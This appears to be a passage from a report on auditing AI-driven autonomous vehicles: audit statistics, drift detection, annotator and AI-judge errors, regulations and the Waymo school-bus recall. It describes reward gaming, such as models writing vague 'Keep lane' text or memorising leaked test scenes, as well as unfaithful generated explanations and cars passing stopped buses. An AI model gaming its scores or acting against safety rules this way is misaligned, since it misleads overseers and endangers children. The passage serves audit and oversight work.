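Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 1 percent of passenger messages are false. If exactly 1 percent were false, a random sample of *n* messages would contain no false ones with probability 0.99*ⁿ*. For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be no more than 5 percent:

*n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1*

The auditor therefore needs to sample 299 messages and find all of them true. To allow for one false message, the auditor has to plan a sample of 473 from the start, because drawing more messages only after a failure would give the system a second chance to pass.

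Good systems often fail this test. If 1 message in 200 is false, which is well within the limit, the chance of drawing 299 true ones is only 22 percent. At 1 in 1,000, it is 74 percent. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes far more samples, about 30,000 clean results. For fallback tests, the auditor has to count the runs for each fault separately. If 300 clean runs are split evenly across ten faults, each fault has only 30 runs, which support a failure rate below about 10 percent.

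When a sample does contain failures, the auditor should report a range. Yu and colleagues found 26 inconsistent plans among 100. A common formula for the 95 percent interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

*[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)*

With *p* = 0.26, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the range is about 18 to 35 percent. This range accounts only for random sampling variation, not for the effect of deliberately choosing varied scenes.

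Comparing two releases takes more data. Suppose a company claims that an update has cut inconsistent plans from 26 to 20 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, while accepting a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, the auditor needs

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ (0.26 − 0.20)² ≈ 770*

plans from each release. A fall of half that size, from 26 to 23 percent, would take about 3,200. The 770 must also have reliable texts. If only two thirds do, as in DriveAlignBench, people have to label about 1,155 texts per release. At five minutes each, with two people labeling every text, that comes to more than 190 hours of work.

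Running both releases on the same recorded scenes can reduce the number of scenes needed, because a hard scene is then hard for both. If the update fixed failures in 9 percent of the scenes and introduced failures in 3 percent, the net improvement would still be 6 percentage points, but about 260 scenes would be enough to detect it. Using the same scenes doesn't reduce the number needed if the two releases fail on unrelated scenes.

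Random samples from the road are nearly useless for counting a monitor's misses. In the earlier illustration with 1 unsafe plan in 10,000, the best monitor raised no alarm on about 802,000 of a million plans, and 22 of those were unsafe. An auditor who checked 299 of the silent plans would have less than a 1 percent chance of finding any of the 22. Auditors have to measure misses using simulated hazards, hazards staged on a test track or recordings of known incidents, and the resulting rate applies only to hazards of those kinds.

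### Neighboring frames and mixed results

The 299 messages or plans also have to be independent. Neighboring plans are a tenth of a second apart, so they cover almost the same stretch of road with almost the same images. If one is sound, the next probably is too, so checking it adds very little evidence.

Statisticians estimate the loss with

*effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]*

where *m* is the number of plans from each drive and *r* is the correlation between plans from the same drive. Suppose an auditor checks 300 plans, 30 from each of ten drives, and *r* is 0.8. The effective sample is 300 ÷ 24.2, or about 12. If all 300 plans are clean, the auditor can support a failure rate below about 22 percent, but nowhere near the 1 percent that 300 independent plans would support. Taking one random plan from each of 299 drives avoids most of this problem. The drives should also cover different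 cars, places and days, because one dirty camera can affect every drive a car makes that week.

A single overall rate of unreliable texts can hide a serious weakness. In DriveAlignBench, 19 percent of the lane-keeping texts and 62 percent of the lane-change texts were unreliable. If a sample were 80 percent lane keeping and 20 percent lane changes, the overall rate would be about 27 percent. If the next sample had only 10 percent lane changes, the rate would fall to 23 percent, even though neither kind of text had improved. The company could lower its rate in the same way by sending its cars along simpler routes.

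The auditor therefore has to report results separately for each maneuver and for conditions such as night, rain, low sun and roadworks. The auditor also has to oversample small groups. For example, only 3 of the 10 texts about accelerating to overtake were reliable, and the interval around that result, 11 to 60 percent, is too wide to be of much use.

Splitting the results into groups raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. If an auditor compares two identical releases in 20 independent groups, with a 5 percent false-positive rate in each, the chance of at least one false difference is 64 percent. Auditors can limit this risk by naming the most important groups in advance. If any other group shows a surprising result, they should test it on a fresh sample before anyone acts on it.

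### When to repeat the audit

An annual audit would leave most updates unchecked, while a complete audit of every small change would be unaffordable. Specific events should therefore trigger specific tests:

| Trigger | What to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software release | Faithfulness, grounding, monitor and fallback tests | The effect of swapped text rose nearly sevenfold between two Alpamayo models |
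| New area | Grounding and fallback in local conditions, and a drill with local dispatchers | Roads, weather and emergency services differ |
| New or removed sensor | All sensing checks and injected faults | Tesla had to add visibility software when it removed radar |
| Incident or near miss | Records at once, then the tests that should have caught it | The log may be incomplete or overwritten |
| Recall repair | The original failure and variations on it | Waymo's first flood controls failed within a month |
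| Drift alarm | New human labels, split by maneuver and condition | The cause may be the car, the traffic or the labeling |
| Three months without a full audit | Every item that uses logs, with a fleet drill at least once a year | Seasons, worn sensors and new staff change results without an update |

Any change to a prompt, alarm threshold, map or remote setting counts as a release, since it can change how the vehicle drives even if the model weights stay the same. Automated tests can run on every release. Human labeling can wait for releases that change the model, its training or its sensors, as long as small changes don't accumulate for more than three months without it.

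The car's own alarms are not enough to identify every incident, so TRL's framework for monitoring vehicles in use adds other ways of detecting events. Passenger complaints, dispatchers' calls and transit delays can all reveal an event that the car did not record as one. An audit triggered only by an injury would come far too late. ITU (2022) proposes in-service monitoring that also covers near misses and dangerous drops in the software's awareness of its surroundings.

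### Detecting slow drift

Performance can worsen too gradually for any one week to look alarming. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

*S = max(0, previous S + x − k)*

Here *x* is this week's result and *k* is a reference value, usually halfway between the normal level and the level the auditor wants to detect. Good weeks lower *S*, but never below zero, so a long good period can't offset a later decline.

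Suppose an auditor labels 100 independent plans a week and normally finds 26 inconsistent. To detect a rise to 32, the auditor sets *k* at 29 and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds 12.

| Week | Inconsistent plans | Difference from 29 | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 24 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31 | +2 | 3 |
| 6 | 33 | +4 | 7 |
| 7 | 32 | +3 | 10 |
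| 8 | 34 | +5 | 15 |

The alarm comes in week 8. With 100 plans a week, chance alone gives the weekly count a standard deviation of about 4.4. A rule that required a single week's count to be two standard deviations above normal would therefore have needed a count of 35, and would have missed the change. With these settings and a stable system, false alarms should be several years apart on average. A lower threshold would detect drift sooner but cause more false alarms.

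CUSUM can't identify the cause of a change. More lane changes in the sample, a wet month or a new annotator could each have produced this series. The auditor should first compare results within the same maneuver and have someone relabel a few plans from the early weeks. A second CUSUM for unexpected falls is also useful, because a sudden drop in alarms may mean a monitor has stopped working. Since the method is suited to gradual change, even one car driving through a red light needs a separate incident investigation that day.

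### How the audit itself can go wrong

Human labels are less certain than a table of results suggests. In the hazardous scenes that Yu and colleagues collected, the two annotators often disagreed about reliability. They agreed on trajectory safety in 17 of 18 cases and on consistency in 14 of 18. Even a high rate of agreement can be mostly luck. If two people each approve 90 percent of texts at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

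*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

If those two people agree on 90 percent of texts, *κ* is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Labeling errors matter most in a test that allows no failures. In a sample of 299 messages, an annotator who wrongly rejects 1 true message in 100 would fail a perfect system 95 percent of the time. A second person should therefore review every apparent failure. That person must also review a random share of the passes, without knowing which messages passed, because if only failures were reviewed, every correction would favor the company.

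AI judges are cheaper but make errors too. Yu and colleagues ran each judge three times because its answers could vary between runs. One judge rejected a "nudge" that the annotators accepted. Its reason was that the car had moved about 3 meters sideways, although the car had stayed in its lane.

An auditor can correct a judge's overall rate if people have measured its errors:

*true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)*

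With lane evidence, Jev flagged 45 of the 100 pairs. Its recall was 23 ÷ 26, or 0.885, and its false-alarm rate was 22 ÷ 74, or 0.297, so the formula recovers the 26 percent that the annotators found. If Jev flagged 40 percent of the next release's plans, the corrected rate would be about 17 percent. This assumes that Jev's error rates stay the same on the new release, whose output may differ in style. To check that assumption, people need to label part of every new sample. The auditor should also rerun old samples whenever Jev's version changes.

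Tests can also leak into training. Yu and colleagues published DriveAlignBench, so any developer can train on it, deliberately or by accident. A private test leaks more slowly, as engineers study each failure and correct it. Splitting recordings by frame increases the leakage, because one frame can end up in training and a nearly identical one in the test. The auditor should keep test drives and places entirely separate from those used in training, draw new scenes for each audit and compare the results with those from old scenes. If a model fails on 10 of 100 old scenes but 26 of 100 new ones of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the old ones.

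A score can also improve without any leak and without better driving. A model rewarded for grounded text may learn to write "Keep lane" in almost every scene, which is usually true and tells an investigator nothing. A company can cut false alarms by raising the threshold, and reduce mode switches by leaving the car in its degraded mode all day. The auditor should therefore pair each score with one that would get worse under the easy shortcut:

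| Score | Shortcut | Measure to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded texts | Vague text | Share of texts that name the actual hazard |
| Text and trajectory agree | Text that only describes the path | Effect of editing the text, and unsafe trajectories |
| False alarms | A higher threshold | Missed hazards |
| Mode switches | Staying in degraded mode | Time in each mode, and blocked lanes |
| Hotline waiting time | Hanging up or transferring calls | Time until the car moves out of the way |

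## Who audits deployed vehicles, and what they have found

Companies audit their own vehicles, and some also pay outside reviewers. In many countries, a public authority examines a new model before anyone may sell it, a step known as type approval, and follows up once the vehicles are on the road. Government agencies also investigate after something goes wrong.

| Kind of check | Access | Independence | Frequency | Power to stop the cars |
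|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | All data, software and staff | None | Every release, if the company chooses | Immediate, if managers agree |
| Paid outside review | Whatever the company agrees to show | Limited, because the client pays | Often once | None |
| Type approval with follow-up | Documents, spot checks and tests | A public authority decides | Before sale, then after major changes or incidents | Can refuse or withdraw approval |
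| Government investigation | Records the agency can demand by law | High | After somebody reports a problem | Recall or permit suspension, depending on the agency |

Only the company can test every release, but a public body is needed to stop the cars if the company objects. Even an agency with legal powers relies partly on the company to answer honestly. Cruise, for example, failed to report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

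### What the law requires in December 2026

Several of the rules below focus on a company's safety management system, the procedures it uses to find, control and keep track of risks.

| Rules | Status | Safety-management audit | Monitoring in service | Data recording | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 (lane keeping with a driver on standby) | In force | At approval | Report critical incidents | Changes of control, some with causes | Takeover request, then a stop |
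| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | In force | At approval, with spot checks | Report in-service data | 17 kinds of event, with reasons | Stop in the safest possible place |
| UN Regulation 185 (automated driving systems) | Not yet in force | Throughout the system's life | Continuous, with reports | Safety-relevant data | Stop when driving can't continue |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but the full scheme isn't running | Left to later regulations | Government must assess performance | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations |
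| California | In force | State reviews permit applications | Collision reports | Sensor data from 30 seconds before a collision | Must be able to reach a minimal risk condition |
| US federal rules | In force | None | Crash reports | No special recorder | No special standard |
| China | Recording standard in force, driving standards in draft | In draft | Conditions of pilot permits | Required for new models since January 2026 | In draft |

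None of the provisions in the table requires a test of whether an explanation is true or affected the driving. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) comes closest. For each event, such as a minimal risk maneuver or a request to remote staff, the vehicle must record the time, place, software version and "reason for the occurrence, as appropriate." A fault code would probably count as a reason, and the regulation's performance requirements include no test of whether the recorded reason is correct.

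The time stamps may also be too coarse for an investigator. They need to be accurate only to within one second, and a car at 54 km/h travels 15 meters in that time. These details come from the original 2022 text, which the Commission amended in March 2026.

To approve a vehicle, an authority or its technical service uses spot checks and tests to confirm that the manufacturer's safety argument meets the requirements. It must also confirm that the manufacturer follows the processes it describes. The regulation gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible limit. To demonstrate this rate with 95 percent confidence from driving data alone, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take 1,000 days, and the software would change many times before then. An authority therefore has to rely heavily on arguments,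 simulations and audits of processes.

The EU fallback rule is more specific. A vehicle should normally brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared and stop in the safest possible place. After a crash, it may resume normal driving only when self-checks or an operator has confirmed that it is in a safe state. This wording might not have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the woman. Pulling over can be a minimal risk maneuver rather than normal driving, so the car might not have needed confirmation. Its self-checks could also have confirmed a safe state if the car had lost track of her.

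### The UN rules that take effect next

In June 2026, a UN forum voted for identical requirements for self-driving cars under two treaties, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Under the 1958 treaty, the requirements become UN Regulation 185, and countries that apply it accept one another's approvals. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition of approvals.

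Regulation 185 isn't binding yet. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft on July 30, and it becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that the version under the 1998 Agreement, Global Technical Regulation 26, takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking.

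Both versions require audited safety management, credible test environments and continuous monitoring after deployment, according to UN News (2026). Japan's representative explained that they rely on these more than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, in a session reported in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits software that changes often. But a company with well-run procedures could still never test whether its cars' explanations are faithful, if nobody there has identified unfaithful explanations as a risk.

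In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider requirements specific to end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper, Japan is concerned that people can't easily examine how such a system makes decisions, reproduce what it did or find the root cause of an accident. Intervention tests and complete logs address all three concerns, but the group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

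A Dutch proposal from the same month would regulate AI through a company's management processes, without requiring AI tests for each product or new approval after a model update. This would save a great deal of work, but it is hard to reconcile with the Alpamayo experiments, in which the text's influence on the driving changed greatly from one model to the next. The United Kingdom has also pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them.

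### National rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It lets the government suspend a vehicle's authorization. It also makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, the kind of failure that occurred at Cruise. But much of the Act depends on later regulations, and the government planned to start the full scheme only in the second half of 2027.

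In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. NHTSA does not approve new technology in advance, as it told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). It learns about many problems through its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. The 2025 version gives them five days to report serious ones.

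Crash reports miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody, and near misses could fill part of that gap. Research that the European Commission presented to the UN group used 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an existing dataset. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, meaning it would rate a random crash as riskier than a random normal drive about 88 percent of the time.

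NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on safety management, safety cases, remote assistance and other subjects, and is accepting comments until July 31, 2027.

California can suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise. Since July 2026, police there can also send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law, which creates a record independent of the company. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reports that the state barred Waymo from freeways in November after its cars entered sections closed for roadworks. This needs confirmation, because an Albanian news site is a weak source for a Californian decision.

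China is still drafting mandatory standards for automated driving. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standards will build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

### Voluntary standards and paid reviews

Two voluntary standards help auditors decide what to look for. UL 4600 sets out what should go in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements that show when the argument no longer holds. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI components, including their training data and typical errors.

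Neither standard guarantees a check of explanations. A company whose safety case doesn't rely on generated reasoning could leave the subject out, even if its engineers use that reasoning every day.

Edge Case, a firm that specializes in autonomous-system safety, spent three months reviewing the safety case for Aurora's driverless trucks. It checked the structure of the whole argument, and what it called a representative sample of the evidence, against UL 4600, federal guidance and other industry standards. Edge Case concluded that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained," according to *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*.

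Edge Case judged the argument and its upkeep favorably, but that judgment does not measure how often the trucks make mistakes. The sample supports a conclusion about the evidence Edge Case did not review only if Edge Case chose it without Aurora's influence. Even if a reviewer checks 59 randomly chosen items and finds no defects, as many as 5 percent of the rest could still be defective.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Aurora disclosed this and said he had no part in selecting the project or in reviewing or influencing the findings. This reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because the reviewers were assessing a company run by one of their firm's directors. A second review by an unconnected firm would be more convincing, especially if it published the defects it found.

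Waymo's outside reviews have been narrower. The company says the German testing firm TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance and its work with first responders in 2025. Both are good subjects for an audit because they directly affect what happens in the street. But a reviewer can confirm that staff have training and procedures without measuring how they perform when hundreds of cars need help. The long waits on Waymo's hotline during the San Francisco blackout that December show why such an audit needs a drill, though they don't show that the reviewers were wrong.

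Waymo reports 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have in the same cities. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that outside analyses by Ars Technica and Understanding AI support the company's claim to be safer. A fleet can have good crash statistics despite a specific dangerous behavior if that behavior has not yet injured anyone, as was the case when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

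### The Cybercab audit

Some audits have little to do with how a vehicle drives. NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs hours after the company launched paid rides in Austin. The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, and federal standards generally require manual controls. The agency wants to know how Tesla determined that the vehicle complies, according to International Business Times Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi Hours After Austin Launch*.

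The result, favorable or not, would not show how well a Cybercab drives, including whether it stops for pedestrians. Zoox is an example of the difference between regulatory compliance and driving performance. The company certified its vehicle, which has no manual controls, then withdrew the certification after an NHTSA investigation and later received a formal exemption. The exemption took effect in July 2026, the same month Zoox recalled its software over the smoke incident in Las Vegas.

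### School buses and a disputed repair

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

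School districts had already collected evidence. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May, each with video, and Austin's had documented 19 since the school year began. In one Austin case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. None of these incidents caused an injury, so a system based on crash reports would have missed them.

Waymo finished updating its fleet on November 17. Three days later, the Austin district asked it to stop driving when children board and leave buses, from 5:20 to 9:30 am and 3 to 7 pm, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025). CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that, according to the district, Waymo refused and had received its 20th citation by December 1. Although the district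 had some of the best evidence, it had no power to stop the cars.

In December, Waymo filed a voluntary recall of more than 3,000 vehicles. The cars stayed in service because the recall consisted of the update Waymo had already installed. Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had made the cars better than human drivers at this task.

Reports differ on how many violations followed the repair. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives at least five in Austin, which is hard to reconcile with the 19 incidents in the district's November letter and the 20 citations by December 1. The district may have been counting from an earlier update. To tell whether an incident happened before or after a repair, an auditor has to record which software version contains the repair and when each car received it.

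### Two ways to pass a stopped bus

In its recall filing, Waymo said its cars drove on because they had instructions not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. If a car waiting for a bus concluded that it was in the way, it "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle," according to the filing, as quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*.

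This explanation is plausible, but Waymo wrote it after the incidents. An auditor could test it by replaying the recorded encounters with the priority-vehicle rule switched off. If the simulated cars then waited, the rule was probably the cause.

The recall covered software released from August 20, 2025, but Atlanta's schools said their incidents began in May. If a car passed a bus before August 20, either the fault was older than the filing indicated or that incident had another cause.

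A later failure, after the repair, had a different cause. At 7:55 am on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question, "Is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No," and the car passed the bus. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports this from preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency.

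This happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to drive. The car had stopped correctly, so it might have passed a test of the driving software alone. The failure occurred because a human agent gave a wrong answer and the system acted on it without an effective check. Engineers could make the car stay stopped when its own sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers.

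The Waymo car was one of six vehicles that made the mistake of passing the bus that morning. This doesn't show whether Waymo performs better than people, because comparing them requires the number of violations per encounter for both groups.

### Did the repair work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the repair was adequate and why incidents continued. Most of the reported incidents happened after November 17, 2025, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026).

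This sounds like proof that the repair failed, but the period after the repair was also much longer. Waymo released the first affected software 89 days before it finished the update, and another 354 days passed before the new inquiry. If the repair had halved the daily rate of incidents, the share that came after it would still be

*0.5 × 354 ÷ (0.5 × 354 + 89) = 67 percent*

A majority of incidents after the repair therefore shows only that the incident rate did not fall by more than about three quarters. This estimate is rough because schools close for the summer, the number of cars changes, and people may report more incidents after publicity.

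Waymo told Reuters that it had significantly improved its cars' behavior and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If this is correct, it is fairly strong evidence of improvement. Waymo had earlier received 20 citations in Austin in about 15 weeks, or 1.3 a week. If it then received none there in 20 school weeks, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the weekly rate would be 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15, about a ninth of the earlier rate.

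But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it and acts on it. The number of citations could also fall if Waymo's cars encountered fewer buses. Waymo and NHTSA could both be right if the November recall update was inadequate and later updates solved the problem.

An audit could have answered the question much sooner. Before releasing the repair, Waymo could have replayed every recorded bus encounter and staged new ones on a test track, including some in which remote staff gave wrong answers. An independent auditor could then have counted violations per encounter on the road. If the auditor had found no violations in 299 randomly chosen encounters, that would have supported the claim that the violation rate was below 1 percent. A fleet driving 2 million miles a week would probably pass that many stopped buses within days or weeks, whereas the recall query began almost a year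 after the repair.
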